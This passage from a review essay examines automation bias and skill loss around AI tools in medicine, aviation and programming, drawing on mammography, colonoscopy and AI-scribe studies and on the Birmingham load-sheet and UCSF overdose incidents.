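In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), which Sánchez also reviews, Dratsch and colleagues studied wrong advice instead of missing advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but attributed to a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

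| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This result fits poorly with the survey of explainable-AI experiments, which supports the view that experts doing familiar work show little automation bias. However, the figures overstate the practical danger, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and a wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer. Part of each gap also exists because correct suggestions helped.

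Experience seems to offer more protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI gave a false alert, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

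One explanation is that an alert points to a particular place, where an expert can look and recognise a harmless quirk of the artery. A suggested rating for a whole image gives the expert less to check, and a missing alert gives them nothing to check. This would also explain why Taib's experienced readers coped with false alarms but overlooked unmarked cancers. The studies are small and used different tasks, so the explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, assessors who test a tool only by inserting false alarms will get encouraging results, but only for the less dangerous kind of error.

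### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can offer a diagnosis together with a fluent argument for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested what happens when that advice is wrong in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were given the original recommendations, and half were given versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

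Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so these averages probably understate the damage where the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered the average score by about 23 percentage points and the share of cases with the correct diagnosis first by about 29.

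According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, so making a tool optional may not do much to limit reliance on it.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the problem but can't show whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did better or worse than doctors working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

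People defer to other people as well as to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. In practice, a flawed model may mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague would, because many hospitals can be using it on the same day.

Sánchez suggests that whether advice helps depends on how hard it is to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis of a complicated case may have to do much the same reasoning as without the advice, which removes most of the reason for asking. This is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as an untested hypothesis.

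### Explanations, confidence scores and independent judgement

Designers often try to reduce over-reliance by showing users what the software's output is based on. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI that highlighted the parts of the image its output was based on. In cases designed so that the AI's output conflicted with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time without the highlighting and about 17% of the time with it. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

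According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations produced by a separate method after the AI has reached its answer, so they may not reflect how it got there. The kind of explanation may also matter. A radiologist can check a highlighted area and find nothing there, whereas a persuasive paragraph mainly gives a doctor another reason to agree. Such a paragraph could help software qualify for the American decision-support exemption even if it doesn't help anyone catch mistakes.

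TechTarget reports that Dratsch and colleagues suggested showing users how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Their experiment tested none of these measures. A confidence score would help only if it tended to be low when the software was wrong. Software that misses a faint tumour might report high confidence that the breast is healthy, and a reader who saw that score could be even less likely to look again.

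A doctor could instead commit to a judgement before seeing the software's. Sánchez recommends that doctors list the possible diagnoses before consulting an AI, but notes that nobody has evaluated how this affects their performance. Forming a view first should prevent doctors from anchoring on the software's advice. But it takes time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time may not enforce the practice for long.

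Triage software has to run before the radiologist forms an opinion, because its purpose is to decide which scan the radiologist opens first, but a hospital can still hide the flag. In the head-scan study where reporting times fell from 512 minutes to 19, the software reordered the list without the radiologists knowing. Flagged patients still got faster reports, and the radiologists had no visible flag to defer to or miss. They might eventually have guessed from a scan's position in the list, but the study shows that a hospital can benefit from sorting without displaying the software's assessment. Hiding the flag would not suit tools that alert a stroke team directly.

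### When doctors ignore good advice

Warnings about over-reliance could do harm if they lead people to reject advice that is usually right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

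The doctors would probably have done better if they had copied the model's answers. The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or written poor prompts and never received the best answers. Distrust is a plausible cause, since studies of algorithmic advice often find that people override it even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics.

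*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a test in which an AI read each mammogram first and a human read it second. The human readers missed 45 cancers. In 13 of these cases, fewer than a third, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the human dismissed the flag. The AI had missed the other 32 as well. The counts don't show whether the lack of a flag contributed to the humans missing those 32.

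Telling doctors to trust AI less might have helped the group given flawed advice in Qazi's trial, but it could have deprived the doctors in Goh's trial of any help they were getting. How much users should rely on AI advice depends on how often it is wrong and whether they can tell when it is.

The largest trial in Sánchez's review suggests that relying on AI can make patients safer overall. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. That rate should have been higher with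 AI if radiologists had been overlooking many more of the cancers that the AI missed.

This result is compatible with the losses in Taib's eye-tracking experiment, because software can find more cancers that radiologists would have missed than it causes them to overlook. But different women benefit and lose, and a trial that reports only totals cannot show how many are in each group.

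## Loss of skill after regular use of automation

The MASAI trial showed that breast screening can work at least as well when radiologists have AI support as when they don't. It didn't test how well those radiologists would read mammograms alone after years of using the software. A safety assessor needs to know how well people perform alone after long use of a feature whenever the assessment assumes they will take over from it or catch its mistakes.

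### Three reasons for doing worse without the tool

A person who performs badly when a tool is switched off may have lost a skill. For example, a technician who has relied on the factory's ranking for five years may no longer notice hairline cracks.

A newer colleague may do just as badly because they never learned to spot cracks. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, call this failure to learn "upskilling inhibition". Of the 118 specialists in lung procedures they surveyed, 83% were concerned about it and 73% about doctors losing skills they already had. These are opinions from a field where few doctors use AI yet.

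A person may also still have the skill but not use it fully. A doctor who has spent months waiting for a box to appear on a screen might search less actively on a day when there are no boxes.

The remedy for poor performance without the tool depends on the cause. A doctor whose attention has slipped may recover within days, a technician who has lost a skill needs practice, and a newcomer who never learned it needs to be taught. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test people without the tool before they start using it, as soon as it is removed, and again some weeks later. Newcomers have no earlier score, so researchers also need a comparison group that learned without the tool.

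### Why the loss stays hidden

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with a tool from what they can do without it. If *K*₀ is somebody's unaided ability before a period of use and *K*₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, the change is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

Companies usually record only the assisted output, which can improve while Δ*K* is negative.

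Suppose technicians find 80% of cracks alone. The factory then gives them a camera system that finds 90%, and the technicians and the camera miss cracks independently of each other. Together they find 98%. If the technicians' own rate later falls to 40%, the combined rate is still 94%, so the factory's reports look better than before the camera arrived. But the factory now misses 6% of cracks, three times the 2% it missed when the camera was new. When the camera breaks down, the technicians find half as many cracks as they once did.

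Trainees' weaknesses can stay hidden in the same way. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that AI could become a crutch for trainee doctors and hide their lack of skill until the AI is removed. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform where AI may have hidden students' lack of skill. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests.

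### Colonoscopy in Poland

Some of the most useful measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. This software wouldn't be classed as non-safety, because its purpose is to find disease. But hospitals routinely record how often doctors find adenomas, so a loss of skill is easier to detect among endoscopists than among people who use a scheduling tool.

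The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that each one-point increase in this rate corresponds to a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer. It also describes an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7% while it was switched on.

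Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from days without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

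On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A comparison of only the AI and non-AI days after the software was introduced would show a gain of about three percentage points, but both rates were lower than the rate before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in them performed worse than usual without it.

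The low rate on AI days could also be due to some other change. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have looked less thoroughly. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if those initial rates were high by chance.

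Even if the AI caused the decline, a true loss of skill seems unlikely. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated trend in skill is an unlikely explanation, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months of using AI probably didn't make doctors with decades of practice worse at recognizing adenomas, especially since they still worked without it on many days. A lapse in attention fits the timing better, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off.

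In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, arguing that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that researchers still need to establish whether the effect is real.

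### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 mm across.

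The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The table compares their unaided work with that of the Polish endoscopists. An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
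| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Use of AI during the later period | On other days | None |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian result seems to fit "no large loss" better than "no loss". Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23%, and one of 1.12 would mean a rise to about 31%. A fall of six points or more is therefore unlikely, but a fall of four points is consistent with the data. The Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to one of 1.6. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the decline, but it does not rule out a change in the patients as the cause.

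The intervals for the two odds ratios overlap from 0.76 to 0.89. If the true effect were the same in both countries, the two estimates would differ by at least this much by chance about 7% of the time. The studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The seven less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Endoscopists who already had high rates did most of the later procedures, which makes the group appear to have kept more than half of the improvement. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, the researchers found almost no change between the periods before and after AI use, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). These doctors were still gaining experience throughout the trial, so they might have been expected to improve. Without a similar group that never used AI, the trial can't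 show whether using the software limited their improvement.

### Can both results be right?

The two studies used different measures. Many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are very small, and inattentive doctors may miss those first. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed such a loss. In Poland, doctors found almost as many advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, before AI (0.062 per colonoscopy) as after (0.063). This is consistent with doctors mainly missing smaller growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the figures don't rule out a fall of nearly half.

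Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect on attention may have faded in Norway. The researchers averaged results over the whole period after removal, so a brief drop at the start might not show in the average.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) examined a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 procedures, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, although the other rooms kept using it. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates even improved without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that people can improve over three years for other reasons, which might have hidden some harm from the AI.

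The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on the software too little to lose skill. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some endoscopists in the trial disliked its sound alerts. If they largely ignored the software, the trial is weak evidence about people who depend on such tools.

The patients also differed, as about 13% of those in Norway had inflammatory bowel disease, while the Polish study excluded patients with it. The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced endoscopists is not adjusted for patients' age, sex or reason for having the procedure. A stronger test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it and track their results each week.

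### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

If the autopilot fails, pilots can't postpone landing until it works again. In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two colleagues cited *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group concerned mainly with private flying, similarly warned that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to controlled flight into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). In these accidents, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. General aviation has about 40 of them a year, and roughly half are fatal.

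The committee also warned that an autopilot can hide ice on the wings, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor while it holds the aircraft steady. A pilot flying by hand might feel the controls getting heavier, but one using the autopilot may not learn of the problem until the autopilot disconnects. That pilot must then fly an aircraft that has become harder to control, with skills that are out of practice.

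In a study of 41 of these accidents, 11 pilots had continued into cloud or poor visibility while flying under rules that require them to see where they are going. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments alone. Those six may have lost that skill since qualifying, but Walsh doesn't report how recently they had practised or whether their autopilots were on, so these deaths can't be counted as evidence of skill loss. The committee also credits newer cockpit technology with reducing this type of accident overall. It recommends that pilots practise flying by hand and learn how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

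### Learning with an AI assistant

Experiments with AI assistants provide better evidence about skills that people never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026), and they weren't significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and fixing errors). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills needed to check AI-written code, so using the assistant reduced the learning that programmers would need to supervise it.

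The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer and averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, which suggests that general experience doesn't guarantee that someone will learn a new tool while using AI.

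*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of those who had not. Recalling a line is different from finding a fault in it, but someone who barely remembers a program may take longer to repair it.

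Other experiments are better evidence of reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. They gave some of the adults access to AI, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others.

The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weaker participants could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who said they asked for hints scored 76%.

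The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and adults don't forget how to add fractions in that time. These participants had practised less than the others, and some may have stopped trying. They were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, so the result may not apply to a pilot in an emergency.

Longer studies have found both harm and benefit. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice and not detectably worse on the exam. In a trial by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and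 Reyes found that access to an assistant improved unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to teams in elite competitions. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused the difference, but it suggests that two people can submit equally good code while one learns much less.

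Fan concludes that these studies don't show whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly warns that a poor score soon after using AI doesn't establish lasting skill loss.

### Which skills can people give up?

People have always stopped practising skills that machines made unnecessary, and trying to preserve every skill would take time away from more useful ones. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that shifting a task to AI becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is unavailable, impaired or misleading.

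Accepting the loss of a skill is a reasonable position, but it requires more than showing that the tool usually does the task better. A skill can safely disappear if the tool is always available when people need it, people can detect the tool's errors without the skill, and no other important task uses the skill.

The availability a tool needs depends on whether the work can wait. A tool that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year. A clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies for a day, so it may not need doctors who can work well without AI, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately.

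Errors are often hard to detect. A colonoscopy tool that misses an adenoma gives no sign of it, so only somebody who can recognise an adenoma will notice the mistake. Even a calculator requires some skill of its user. A nurse who misplaces the decimal point when entering a dose needs enough arithmetic to see that the answer is ten times too large.

Automating one task can also weaken people's skill at others, and this effect is the easiest to overlook. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect details such as a command's exact form to matter less as people use more AI. Software can also catch many of those mistakes automatically. But programmers learn debugging partly by writing code that doesn't work and finding out why. Even if nobody needs them to write code, programmers who stop may never learn how to check it.

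In the factory, technicians could safely forget which machine comes next on the old inspection round, because the company can print a backup list every week and anybody can check it against the register for missing machines. But they still need to be able to recognise an early crack, because the ranking tool doesn't examine brackets, nothing warns them when it is wrong, and they need the same skill for other equipment.

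For skills that have to be kept, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. A withdrawal test, which removes a feature for a period and measures how well people perform without it, can provide those records. If the AI helps doctors find more disease, practising without it on real patients may mean that some disease is missed. Simulators avoid that risk, though doctors who know they are being tested may search more carefully than they normally would.

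## How checks, staffing and tasks change around a feature

Organisations adapt to a useful feature much as individuals do, but the changes they make to rotas, budgets and procedures can last for years.

Four of these changes can weaken a human safeguard. A manager may drop a check because the feature seems to make it redundant. A department may cut time or staff because the feature is fast. People may reuse the feature's output for a purpose it wasn't designed for. And the manual fallback may disappear because the feature rarely stops working.

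These changes can happen without anyone being careless. The manager sees that the check seldom finds a mistake and may not know what else it catches. The department has to spend its budget where it does the most good. A programmer who designs a booking form can't foresee every later use of the data, and keeping staff ready for an outage that never comes looks wasteful. An airline's miscalculated weights and a hospital's antibiotic overdose, which both involved ordinary software rather than AI, show how such decisions can combine.

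### Passenger titles and take-off weights

Before a flight, pilots receive a load sheet showing how much the aircraft weighs with its passengers and bags. They use it to calculate the engine thrust and speeds they need for take-off. On 21 July 2020, a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Mallorca weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet showed, according to the AAIB (2021), the UK's air accident investigators.

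The airline had recently upgraded its reservation system. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a girl and "Ms" meant a woman, so the system checked in 38 women with the title "Miss" as children. It gave each of them a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of a woman's 69 kg.

The software used each passenger's title to choose a weight, and the pilots used the total weight to plan the take-off. Somebody who assessed the title field by itself would probably expect a mistake to cause nothing worse than a wrongly addressed letter. Before the upgrade, staff had discussed how titles differ between countries but not how they affect weights, and none of their acceptance tests covered that effect.

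Staff noticed the fault on the first flight after the upgrade, on 10 July, when three women appeared as children. They began checking the next day's bookings by hand and changing "Miss" to "Ms" for adults. On 17 July the programmers added an automatic correction, but it couldn't change the booking of anyone who had already checked in. The teams making the manual corrections didn't work at weekends, and online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday. A programmer was also modifying the automatic correction that Monday, which may have stopped it from working.

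The pilots were the last safeguard. The load sheet listed 65 children, while the flight plan had predicted 29, and the take-off weight was 1,606 kg below the plan. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because he had seen passengers change their trips at short notice earlier in the pandemic. Both pilots then calculated the take-off performance independently, as the procedure required, but they both used the load sheet, so they couldn't detect its error by comparing their results.

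The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised the aircraft's safe operation. The pilots had allowed for a slight tailwind, but the wind was calm, so the thrust they set (88.3% of the engine's rated fan speed) was slightly more than the aircraft needed (88.2%). With the tailwind they had assumed, it would have needed 88.9%. The incident is good evidence that several checks can miss the same error, but it doesn't show that the flight came close to an accident.

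### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at a University of California hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). More exact accounts put the number at 38½. Wachter, then the hospital's chief of hospital medicine, made the case central to his book *The Digital Doctor*.

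The mistake happened while a doctor was correcting an order. Salber (2015) explains in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* that a pharmacist had asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, or one pill. The ordering software kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when she typed 160, she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed, or 38½ pills.

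PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety guide funded by the US government, describes a case in which software warned a doctor that a dose was too high, but colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". That advice is easier to understand in a hospital where most alerts don't matter. In one study the guide cites, primary-care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day.

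The order then went to a robot that packages pills. The hospital had installed it in 2010 for $7 million and had stopped having a pharmacist check its work. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter the reasoning was that "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate", quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type.

The robot accurately packed what the doctor had ordered. But a pharmacist checking for packing mistakes also sees the dose, and would very likely have questioned 38½ pills. The robot removed the need to check for packing mistakes, but not the need to check the dose. Suppose a pharmacist used to find five packing mistakes a day and stop one dangerous order a year. Once the robot has almost eliminated packing mistakes, the check looks like a waste of money. The dangerous order may not be counted at all, because catching it was never the official purpose of the check.

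The nurse who gave the boy the pills thought the dose seemed large. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the barcode instead. The scan confirmed the dose because it could only check the pills against the order, which was wrong. The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward, and Salber adds that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but eventually recovered.

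The barcode system and the robot were meant to reduce errors as well as save work, so they were partly safety features. They probably did reduce errors overall. Wachter told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports his estimate that the old paper process could take up to 50 steps. The hospital would not necessarily have been right to keep checking every package, but pharmacists could have checked only those with an unusual number of pills. That would have taken far less time and caught this order.

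### AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that health services in England use 27 of them, and that the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has not classified them as medical devices. They therefore don't have to pass the safety and effectiveness tests that devices face before use, though the MHRA published guidance in August 2026. The US exemption for decision-support software is a poor fit for a scribe that only writes down what happened, because it makes no recommendations.

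Other people use a scribe's note after a clinician approves it. The next doctor treats it as a record of what happened, and its contents may go into a letter to the patient. This weakens the case for treating scribes as office tools, which is that they save typing and a clinician approves every word. Stanciuc describes a case from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England in which a test result read "null demyelination", meaning that the patient did not have this kind of nerve damage. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told that they had the damage. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

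Some errors are easier to spot than others. In a Dutch-language example from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a clinic's AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. A tired cardiologist would probably notice the first error but might assume the chemotherapy advice belonged there.

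### How often the notes are wrong

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of those drafts left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. The doctors judged that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would receive about one such draft a day.

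The scribe's vendor also measured how much doctors edited the drafts. The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the 960 notes with available data unedited. They may still have read those notes, because 68% of the assessed drafts had no errors that concerned them. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, which could reflect differences in how carefully they checked, their writing style or their type of patient. To find out whether doctors miss errors, researchers would need to compare the errors in each draft with those left in the signed note.

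*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* similarly reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing. They made the most changes to the assessment and plan, where a doctor records the diagnosis and what to do next. Clinicians therefore don't accept everything the AI scribe writes, though an error in the patient's history may get less attention.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving a real patient. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each reported error. About 31% of the notes had at least one error that the reviewers did not refute. Two clinicians who reviewed samples of those errors agreed with 32 of 33. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they couldn't examine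 the patient, but the note included physical examination findings describing the patient's rash.

The measured rate depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. When Fox and colleagues changed how strict the reviewers were, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a vendor's researchers that found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. That could be a higher rate than 11.5% of notes, because if such errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

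Doctors also make mistakes in notes. Fox and colleagues describe another vendor's comparison in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes doctors wrote for the same visits. They also cite a test in which 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality. These studies suggest that AI drafts add errors, but fewer than the AI figures alone would imply.

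Omissions may be the hardest errors to correct in AI-written notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can delete a false statement on sight but must remember the consultation to notice a missing one. Doctors who write their own notes have to recall the visit, so writing serves as an informal check. When an AI scribe writes the note instead, that check is lost, even though no one decided to remove it.

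A summary of the patient's record can repeat errors in the notes. Software can help with some of these errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. But the test did not cover information the summaries left out.

### What happens to the time saved

With a scribe, the cardiology clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* spent about 30% less time documenting each visit, and its doctors could look at their patients instead of a keyboard. Whether safety improves may depend on how a clinic uses the time saved.

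Suppose a doctor has 320 minutes for patients each day and spends 15 minutes on each consultation and five on the note. That allows 16 patients. An AI scribe cuts the work on each note to two minutes, so the clinic books 18 patients, which takes 306 minutes. The two extra patients benefit by being seen sooner. But the doctor has only two minutes to check each draft for mistakes. If careful checking takes three minutes, the day's work takes 324 minutes, and the doctor will have to rush some checks or finish late.

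If the scribe stops working, the same 18 patients need 360 minutes, 40 more than the doctor has. The clinic has lost its manual fallback because it gave the time the scribe saved to other patients, not because the doctor has forgotten how to write a good note. Every outage then leads to rushed notes or cancelled appointments, so an outage may no longer be a benign failure.

### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

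Engineers can face the same pressure when they use AI for a hazard analysis. A hazard missing from the analysis may never get a safeguard, so the drafting tool can affect safety even if it looks like office software.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, an independent researcher's theoretical paper, describes four ways in which an AI draft can make the engineers who review it less effective:

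- **Scope framing:** The draft influences which kinds of hazard seem relevant. An AI might describe a care robot's hazards in terms of collisions and mechanical faults, and reviewers might then overlook how a person with dementia would respond to the robot.
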